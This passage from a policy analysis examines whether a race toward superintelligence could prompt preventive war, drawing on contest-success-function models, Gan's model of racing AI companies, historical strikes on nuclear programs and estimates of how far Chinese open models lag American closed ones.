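Clark notes that this leaves officials with a problem. Explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, but leaving them uninformed seems reckless. He appears to think that informing them is still the natural choice, though not an obviously safe one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that gives some support to the worry. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive government response,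 which would require cutting short the usual decision-making procedures.

In a later article, which RAND summarized in November 2025, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues identify preventive war as one of six ways AI could lead to war. The others include economic upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, accidents involving military AI, and bad advice from AI systems. The researchers expect none of the six to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the damage from mistakes. These restraints have a good record, but only in a world where no state could expect its rival to escape nuclear deterrence altogether. Deterrence would give leaders less reason for restraint if they expected a rival to escape it.

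### How the case for racing gives rivals a reason to attack

The beliefs behind an American race for superintelligence are that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put survival first. Without defending these beliefs, Katzke and Futerman ask what a rival would do if it held them too.

In that case, a Chinese government that sees an American superintelligence project nearing completion must expect to lose its ability to deter the United States. It would be rational for China to consider attacking first, just as racing is supposed to be rational for the United States.

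Katzke and Futerman argue that an attack is possible despite the threat of nuclear retaliation, because it could be limited to cyber operations, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons aimed at data centers and chip factories. Each side would still want to avoid an all-out nuclear war, so the attacker might judge that the Americans would hold back. Non-nuclear weapons could make an attack more likely, because full retaliation would seem less likely. In the rule, a limited attack reduces K without reducing q much.

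They see only three ways in which a state could race without a serious risk of war.

- Its rivals might not have understood what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing, and there would be no reason to race against them.
- It might hide its progress. This is unlikely, since rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked its secrets to the Soviet Union.
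- Its rivals might think they could still win. This requires a very close race, without the comfortable lead that advocates of racing say would leave time for safety work.

Espionage makes the situation worse. If spies can steal the leader's work, the leader cannot build the advantage it was racing for, but security tight enough to stop them gives rivals more reason to use force. Such security may also require the leader to put its project in fewer places, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

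However, the three exceptions leave out q, since a rival that understands superintelligence, sees the project clearly and expects to lose will still not attack if it thinks the attack would fail. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore weaker against a program that has spread its computing across hundreds of sites than against one that has concentrated it for secrecy. The argument also does not count against wanting the United States to stay ahead in AI for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that pursuing a general technological advantage need not include racing to superintelligence.

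The assumption of a decisive advantage also makes it hard for a rival to time an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage requires a very sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match a gradual one or intervene while it was under way. But a rival that waits for clear evidence of a sudden jump may be too late. It would have to attack earlier, on less evidence, and Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken wars in that situation.

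Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer not to race if they could trust each other to hold back. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too.

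That result depends on the payoff to a lone winner. Katzke and Futerman put this payoff at only 2 because the winner risks war, losing control of its AI, and losing its democracy to whoever controls the AI. A government that thought it could avoid these dangers might put the payoff at 15. Each state would then want to race regardless of what the other did, and trust would not help. Advocates of racing and of cooperation can therefore agree that the prize is enormous and disagree mainly about whether the winner could keep it.

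### Reasons to doubt that states would attack

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) accept that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but give several reasons why this might not happen with AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction and so put r close to zero. Destroying a rival's program might also be impossible, since cyberattacks may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

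None of these doubts is permanent. Disbelief in superintelligence could fade quickly, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Those missiles did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, so a government that expected a rival to gain one might accept a larger risk.

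They also worry that a war might begin over something other than AI. An AI race would add to existing tension between China and the United States over Taiwan, making a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Such a war could start without either side deciding to attack an AI program, but once it had begun, each side would have much less to lose by hitting data centers.

### What states did about nuclear programs

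Nuclear programs are the closest precedent. A government sees a rival building something that will make the rival much stronger, and has a few years in which it could use force to stop the program. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do either if they had fought the other country before, if the two had divergent foreign policy interests, or if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

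All three factors make the future weapon more frightening, so they affect L. They also resemble Burdette and Demelash's variable for whether conflict seems inevitable. The finding supports the view that the size of the expected loss matters, but the data mostly concern attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, which could not threaten retaliation on the scale that China or the United States could today.

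The American government debated whether to act against China's nuclear program and decided that the loss it faced from a Chinese bomb was too small to justify acting early. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

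In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power and would not justify the high military risks and political damage of an attack. American intelligence about the Chinese facilities was also incomplete, and China could have rebuilt them. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack unprovoked. They kept open the option of hitting the facilities if war broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb a month later.

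Johnson's planner turned out to be right that the United States could live with a nuclear-armed China. But his reasoning depended on the United States keeping a huge nuclear advantage, so it would not reassure a government that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenseless. The same four terms that weighed against attack in 1964 could favor it if L were very large.

Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking a Chinese program that had already produced weapons. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. China had ignored Soviet requests to negotiate, but took the danger seriously once the director of the CIA told journalists that Moscow had been sounding out other governments about a strike. China agreed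 to talks that autumn, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) describes the episode.

This case is closer to an AI rivalry, since both states had nuclear weapons. China had few, but if a Soviet strike had missed some of them, China could have destroyed a Soviet city, and the Soviet Union could also have faced a long war with a very large army. The Soviet Union may never have intended to attack, but its threat was enough to bring China to negotiations. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage can restrain AI projects in a comparable way. But China only had to start talking and could keep its nuclear program. A state told to abandon superintelligence would find that demand much harder to accept.

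States have attacked when they thought the loss would be large and the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), found that Iraq had pursued the bomb only half-heartedly before the attack and began a determined secret program afterwards. The attack delayed one route to a weapon, but in the rule, an attack like this raises r for the future even if it succeeds.

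Strong defenses did not prevent an attack on Iran's nuclear program. Iran had built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, beyond the reach of any bomb Israel had, which lowered q for Israel acting alone. But Israel could still attack the rest of the program and hope for help from an ally with larger bombs. Israel, whose leaders called an Iranian bomb a threat to their country's existence, began a bombing campaign on June 13, 2025. Nine days later the United States joined in, dropping its heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow and also striking the sites at Natanz and Isfahan.

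American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years, and international inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were at war again, though over more than nuclear facilities. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of how language models forecast that conflict as it unfolded, describes the killing of Iranian leaders, the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and the entanglement of neighboring countries. Iran also bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It did this without a nuclear weapon, so an attacker should expect a much higher K from a state with hundreds of them.

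## How sharply victory turns on a small lead

A government that expects to fall behind in AI also has to judge how much being behind would matter. It can tolerate a small gap if a rival with slightly better AI would win only slightly more often, but if that rival would win almost every time, a small gap is nearly as alarming as a large one. Decisiveness, written m, measures how sharply the chance of winning rises with a small lead.

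The standard way to express it is a contest success function, the kind of formula Garfinkel and Dafoe used to compare attackers and defenders. The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known version in 1980, in work on people who compete for favors such as government licenses. If one side has capability x and the other has y, the first side's chance of winning is

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

This is called the ratio form because only the ratio of x to y matters. The table shows the chance of victory it gives a side with 20 percent more capability than its rival.

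| Decisiveness m | Odds in the leader's favor | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 5 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 20 | 38 to 1 | 97% |

The contest can be pictured as a lottery in which a side's capability determines how many tickets it holds, and m sets how steeply that number rises with capability. A side with 20 percent more capability than its rival holds 20 percent more tickets at m = 1 and about two and a half times as many at m = 5. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, review a derivation of this kind, in which each side's resources determine how many independent attempts it makes and the best attempt wins.

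A high m therefore means luck matters little. The value of m is probably low in a race decided by one unpredictable discovery and should be higher in a race made up of many small steps, because luck averages out. For example, a team that wins 55 percent of its games will win a best-of-21 series about two times in three.

Decisiveness affects the motive for preventive attack because it determines how far a state's chances fall when its rival pulls ahead. With the figures used earlier to illustrate Powell's model, but with the two states starting level, peace fails if the declining state's chance of winning drops by more than 12.5 percentage points. A 20 percent lead for its rival lowers that chance by about 5 points at m = 1 and 21 points at m = 5, so the same lead can cause war in the second case but not in the first.

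### Decisiveness and the advantage of attacking

Decisiveness is different from offense dominance. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a version of the formula with a separate term for the advantage of attacking or defending. Write a for the attacker's chance of winning when the two sides are equal. If the attacker has capability x, its chance is

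a × x^m / (a × x^m + (1 − a) × y^m)

Suppose a is 0.6. Between equal rivals, whoever attacks wins 60 percent of the time at any value of m, so striking first instead of second is worth 20 percentage points. If one side has a 20 percent lead and m is 1, the leader wins 64 percent of the time when it attacks and 44 percent when its rival does, so going first is still worth 20 points. At m = 20, the leader wins 98 percent of the time when it attacks and 96 percent when its rival does, so going first is worth only 2 points.

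High decisiveness can therefore weaken one source of conflict and strengthen another. When one side is clearly ahead, neither gains much by shooting first, so Fearon's gunslingers have less to fear from each other. But a state that expects to fall behind has more reason to fight while the two are still level.

### When the gap matters instead of the ratio

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides. This is the logistic form:

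1 / (1 + e^((y − x) / s))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, and s is a noise term that sets how large a gap must be to matter. A smaller s means a more decisive contest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses this form to model whether states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The ratio and logistic forms can give the same odds at one level of capability and different odds at a higher one. Suppose one side has 12 units of capability and the other has 10, with s = 10 and m = 1. Both formulas give the leader a 55 percent chance of winning. If both sides then become ten times as capable, the ratio form still gives 55 percent, because 120 to 100 is the same ratio. The logistic form gives 88 percent, because the gap has grown from 2 units to 20. When capability is growing fast, the choice of formula can therefore determine whether a constant proportional lead becomes overwhelming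 in the model.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information, and the logistic form suited wars in which the loser has refuges and the winner is tired or distracted. In the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything to a rival that makes any effort, while in the logistic form it keeps some chance of winning. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race would have such a refuge.

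### Why rivals spend more

Both the prize and decisiveness give rivals a reason to spend. For two equal sides competing for a prize V, the ratio form shows how much.

1. A side that spends x against a rival's y expects V × x^m / (x^m + y^m) − x.
2. When the two sides spend the same amount, one more unit of spending raises a side's chance of winning by m / (4x).
3. That unit is worth buying if V × m / (4x) is more than 1, which is its cost. Each side therefore stops at x = mV/4.

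The extra unit slightly raises the chance of winning the prize. A larger V makes each percentage point of that chance worth more, and a larger m means the unit adds more points.

| Prize V | Decisiveness m | Each side spends | Each side's chance | Each side's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 250 | 50% | 250 |

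The spending cancels out because each side still has an even chance of winning. Both would be better off if they could agree to spend nothing and split the prize, but each would then be tempted to cheat.

The rule works only up to m = 2. Above that, each side would spend more than half the prize for an even chance of winning it, so it would do better to drop out. But if one side dropped out, the other would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the first would then have reason to return. So there is no pair of fixed spending levels that both sides would want to keep.

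In the ratio form, some racing always occurs, because if both sides spent nothing, the smallest effort by one would raise its chance of winning from 50 percent to 100 percent. Hirshleifer considered this a flaw, since peace does happen. In the logistic form, the first unit of effort raises the chance of winning by only 1/(4s), so it is worth making only if the prize V exceeds 4s. With s at 25, neither side races for a prize of 100, but both are tempted to race for a prize of 200.

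Rivals may also value the prize differently. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, with s still at 25, one side values it at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and wins 93 percent of the time. The second spends nothing, because it would have to spend more than it could expect to gain. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* adds insurgency and war to the possible outcomes of peace and submission. It identifies better weapons as an important driver of conflict and, less often, of its resolution.

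### Three meanings of "winner-take-all"

Writers use "winner-take-all" for at least three different things. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use it for any contest in which one side gets the whole prize and the other gets nothing, even if the winner is decided largely by luck. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses it for a race in which the first to arrive is almost certain to win. People also use it for a race whose winner cannot later be displaced. These correspond to a large V, a high m and a lasting result, and a race can have any one of them without the others:

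- **A large prize:** A government awards a one-year contract worth billions, but the bids are so alike that the choice is close to random. The prize is large, but a better bid barely improves a company's chances, and the companies compete again next year.
- **High decisiveness:** At a school sports day, the faster of two runners almost always wins. The prize is a ribbon and they race again next year.
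- **A lasting result:** Two free file formats are equally good, and chance decides which becomes standard. The world uses it for decades, but nobody gains much from having designed it.

V already includes how long the gain lasts, so a lasting result usually makes the prize larger. But a gain of 50 a year for two years and a gain of 2 a year for fifty years both add up to 100, even though the loser gets another chance sooner in the first case.

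In AI, evidence about how much a small lead affects who wins is easy to mistake for evidence about how much the winner gains or how long it stays ahead. If customers abandon an AI company the week a rival releases a better model, that contest is highly decisive, but the winner may gain little or soon lose its lead. Conversely, superintelligence could be an enormous prize even if a 20 percent lead today is a poor predictor of who will reach it first.

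### Rivalry without a ruler

Countries have no government above them. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied when rivals in this position can settle into a stable arrangement, where each uses some of its resources to produce and some to defend or seize resources. He found that such an arrangement lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it may break down into disorder or give way to a hierarchy.

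Decisiveness, m, matters because a balance of power is stable only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns. If each extra unit of effort achieves less than the last, a side that is slightly ahead has little reason to press on. If returns increase, it gains by pressing on and can use what it captures to win again. An AI technology that raised m could therefore upset a stable balance of power even if it gave attackers no advantage over defenders.

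Low decisiveness also protects weaker rivals. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argues that poorer contestants often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to fight and so invest relatively more in fighting. The richer side gains on the poorer only when decisiveness is high enough.

In a model from Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey, two sides have resources of 120 and 80. Each divides its resources between weapons and production, and they then fight over everything they have produced. At m = 1, each puts 50 into weapons, which leaves 100 to fight over. Each side is equally likely to win, so the richer side has lost its whole advantage. The poorer side has put 63 percent of its resources into weapons and the richer side 42 percent.

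The poorer side can match the richer side's spending only until its wealth runs out. At m = 4 it puts everything it has into weapons. At m = 8 the richer side outspends it and wins about two times in three, although only about a sixth of their original wealth is left to win. Garfinkel and Skaperdas caution that the poorer side might not catch up completely if the two sides' production depends on each other in other ways. A state with less computing power than its rival could similarly devote a larger share of it to the AI race, but that would help much less if m were high.

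### What models of the AI race assume

Some models of AI rivalry have no separate term for decisiveness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states that have agreed to hold back but might cheat. It uses one parameter for the value of winning and another for the chance that the first state to cheat wins. That chance is close to 50 percent if others detect cheating quickly, and could be much higher if they do not.

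Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing. A side that would have a 50 percent chance of winning if there were no catastrophe expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 from cheating, so it does better by keeping the agreement. With a 90 percent chance it expects 1.62 and would cheat, though the prize has not changed. The chance of winning depends on how long a head start cheating gives and how much a head start of that length helps. Decisiveness refers only to the second.

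Gan does separate the prize from decisiveness, in a model of three competing AI companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and going slower allows more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company, such as losing control of its AI, wipes out what all three stand to gain.

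If they avoid one, each company keeps some value and one also wins a prize, commercial leadership. The chance of winning it follows the logistic form, with the gap measured in months. Gan sets decisiveness so that a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company a year ahead of both of its rivals then wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

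He then asks how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a company accepted it. If the companies followed one common rule, they would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard, the total danger built up over the period, by 0.25 percent. A racing company would require a cut of 8.3 percent, a figure made up of three parts.

| Why the company wants to arrive sooner | Size, percent a month |
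|---|---|
| It prefers to receive its gains earlier | 0.25 |
| It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds | 0.50 |
| Arriving sooner takes chances of winning from its rivals | 7.5 |

The last part is decisiveness per month (0.075) times the number of rivals (2) times the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). Decisiveness and the prize multiply each other, as they do in the spending rule, mV/4, so halving the prize's share has the same effect as halving decisiveness.

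| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Decisiveness halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Decisiveness doubled | 95%, the most possible | 15 months | 81% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

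Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But if the companies already counted all the danger they add, removing the contest would account for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the three figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent.

A company that slows to the pace of the common rule on its own achieves much less. Its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Publishing every finding immediately would remove the contest, since nobody could get ahead, but Gan notes that real releases come with a delay and also reach foreign rivals. He argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the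 race because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

The main weakness is that Gan inferred how decisive the contest is from assumptions instead of observing it. He took the 18-month period and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, and chose the level of decisiveness that would make this rational. His estimate therefore attributes to decisiveness any racing that impatience and shared danger do not explain, but companies might also race because they want revenue, fear foreign competitors or think the danger is small.

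If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, the companies in Gan's model would race at least this fast even without a contest. He cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the figure in his model should be higher because it assumes development at full speed. He describes his numbers as illustrative. The model also leaves out sabotage and war, so it can explain why rivals hurry but not why they would attack.

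Gan summarizes two other recent models. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find that an industry with more companies puts a larger share of a fixed pool of resources into speed. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) study two firms that share the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever only when the risk is low, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to agree on a slower pace.

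### Measuring decisiveness

Nobody appears to have measured m for AI. Even for ordinary warfare, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates in 2007, and by 2011 Jia and Skaperdas had found only a small body of work.

Much of that work uses a data set of battles fought between 1600 and 1989. Rotte and Schmidt (2002) found that better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points and better morale by about 27, while better technology made no clear difference. Increasing the attacker's numerical advantage, for example from 2:1 to 3:1, added only about 5 points, which is roughly what the ratio form gives with m = 0.5.

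This is weak evidence about AI. Most of the battles lasted a day or less, and a small edge in each could add up to a large one over a war. The historians who scored leadership and morale knew who had won, though other researchers checked for bias and found little sign of it. An AI lead might also be unlike any technological advantage in the data. Still, the estimate is far from the values of m at which a 20 percent lead settles the outcome.

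Researchers could estimate m for one kind of cyber conflict by having AI agents with different amounts of computing power attack and defend the same network, and recording how often the better-equipped side wins. They could also use the history of AI companies to measure how often the one with the most computing power reached a new capability first, and how many customers it won by doing so. Neither study would show how much power a lead in AI gives one nuclear-armed state over another.

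Such data would also be hard to interpret. Jia and Skaperdas point out that a side's effort depends on how the contest is going, because a side sure of victory may ease off and one that has lost hope may give up. They also report that the ratio and logistic forms are very hard to tell apart with real data, although they can give very different forecasts for a fast-growing technology.

Spending on AI also cannot separate the size of the prize, V, from how sharply victory turns on a small lead, m. If two equal rivals each spend mV/4, then spending of 50 each is consistent with a prize of 100 and m = 2, a prize of 200 and m = 1, or a prize of 1,000 and m = 0.2. To tell these apart, an observer would need a case in which the value of winning changed while the technology stayed the same, such as after a treaty guaranteed the loser a share of the gains.

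## How large and lasting an AI lead would be

The largest estimates of the prize assume that AI takes over the work of improving AI, that a small lead then widens into a large one, and that the leader uses it to build weapons no rival can match. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this could end in a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Critics doubt each of these steps, and they also doubt that such a lead would last. The value of the prize, V, depends as much on how long the lead lasts as on how large it becomes.

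### From automated research to a strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. A company could run 10,000 copies around the clock. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, the company would fit a decade of progress into a year. A rival that began a few months later would spend those months working at the old speed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader's advantage could last for years or indefinitely, even if its AI did not improve explosively.

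In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive. If AI improved itself very quickly, he thinks a few months might be enough.

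An AI lead could be formidable without overcoming nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance": the leader can subdue adversaries without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would also remove the nuclear deterrent. They list technologies that might do this, such as sensors that reveal every submarine, but only as possibilities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He imagines millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging missiles, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

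In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the 2024 forecasts with later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Nobody can yet test the claim about nuclear weapons, and that record does little to support it.

### Countermeasures and nuclear deterrence

Fearon disputes the military step in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because they make it possible to imagine endless threats. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy AI projects everywhere. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own leaders with such power.

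Fearon argues that AGI could free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation only by enabling either a first strike that destroys the enemy's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike must find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. He doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

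An attacker needs near-certainty against each launcher to have a good chance of destroying them all. If an enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, the chance rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of retaliation. Real failures would often share a cause, such as a faulty sensor, which would make the true odds even harder to estimate.

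The enemy can also adapt. It can build decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could keep submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal, or hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's country. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own.

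Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a larger economy helps against a nuclear-armed state. The United States is far richer and has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to force the Kim regime to give up its nuclear program. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

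The strongest reply is that decoys and new submarines take years to build, and a leading state whose AI was advancing fast enough might act before its rival had them. Fearon accepts that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organization, and that AGI could improve a state's first-strike chances in the meantime. But the leading state would also need time to build its millions of drones. A cyberattack could avoid this delay, though Fearon expects its effects on command systems to be temporary, so a physical attack would still need to follow. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but regards this as fanciful.

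Fearon therefore makes a strong case against a lasting monopoly and a weaker one against a brief period in which a rival's deterrent is in doubt. His countermeasures also have drawbacks. Hiding nuclear devices in foreign cities would preserve deterrence but add risks of accident, theft and misjudgment.

### Narrow gaps and stolen models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, ask whether any state would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to assume that a state that reaches a certain level would dominate every state below it, even one only a level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance might instead require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15.

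A follower can keep the gap narrow by training its model on the leader's outputs. This method, called distillation, is part of the reason catching up can be cheaper than advancing the frontier. A follower can also steal the leader's model. On a widely used five-level scale of AI security, only a company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months.

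Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger but concludes that American companies should secure their work before it happens. In Situational Awareness, he warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which AI improves AI. His forecast of a decisive lead therefore depends on a level of security that the companies had not reached when he wrote.

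A country that steals an AI model also needs chips to run it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman, Sanders and Heim, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in a dataset of large AI systems and China about 15 percent. The dataset ran to March 2025 and covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different. If the five-to-one ratio were right, China could run a fifth as many copies of a stolen AI researcher as the United States could. A research step that took the United States one month might take China five, unless China stole the results too.

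Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could quickly open a wide gap, but they argue that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

### Being first and using AI widely

Technologies such as electricity became powerful as people found uses for them across the economy. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue from this history that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) similarly argues that the United States overtook Britain economically in the late nineteenth century less by inventing the newest technologies than by spreading machine-building skills across its industries.

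Fearon adds that a well-designed drone swarm still has to be built in factories, and that armies have to make thousands of small decisions to use it well. People disagree about those decisions, and better analysis cannot settle every conflict of interest. He suggests that the greatest military gains from AGI may go to whichever country reorganizes its defense industry best.

Supporters of a decisive lead can answer that AI might remove the shortage of people who knew how to use new technologies, which slowed earlier ones. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robot factories and the economy to grow by tens of percent a year, though he says unknown frictions could slow this down. Software can be deployed without building factories, so a lead would probably give an advantage in cyberattack first.

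Because adoption matters, a country could gain much of the benefit of AI without having built the best model. V for the race to build AGI could then be small even if the stakes of using it well were very large.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers often compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The gap between the two is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because most of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American. It is only rough because American companies also publish open models and Chinese companies keep some closed.

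To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers score models on a set of tests and find when a closed model first reached the open model's score. On the research institute Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 152 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158. The confidence ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so a single pair of models is weak evidence and the averages are more useful.

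The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used its own tests to compare publicly released models from both countries. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects narrower measurements, including how well models reason about photos of furniture assembly.

| Published | What researchers compared | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
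| May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months | CAISI |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Some observers thought the gap had almost closed when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, found that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

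However, developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and a follower looks closest to the frontier just after it releases a model. Epoch AI's October figure for cyber tasks, which came three months after the release of Kimi K3, still showed a lag of more than half a year.

The public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* found a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Part of the difference may be because outside companies host open models and run them less well than their developers would. CAISI's estimate leaves out models that companies have built but not released. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the real gap is larger than eight months.

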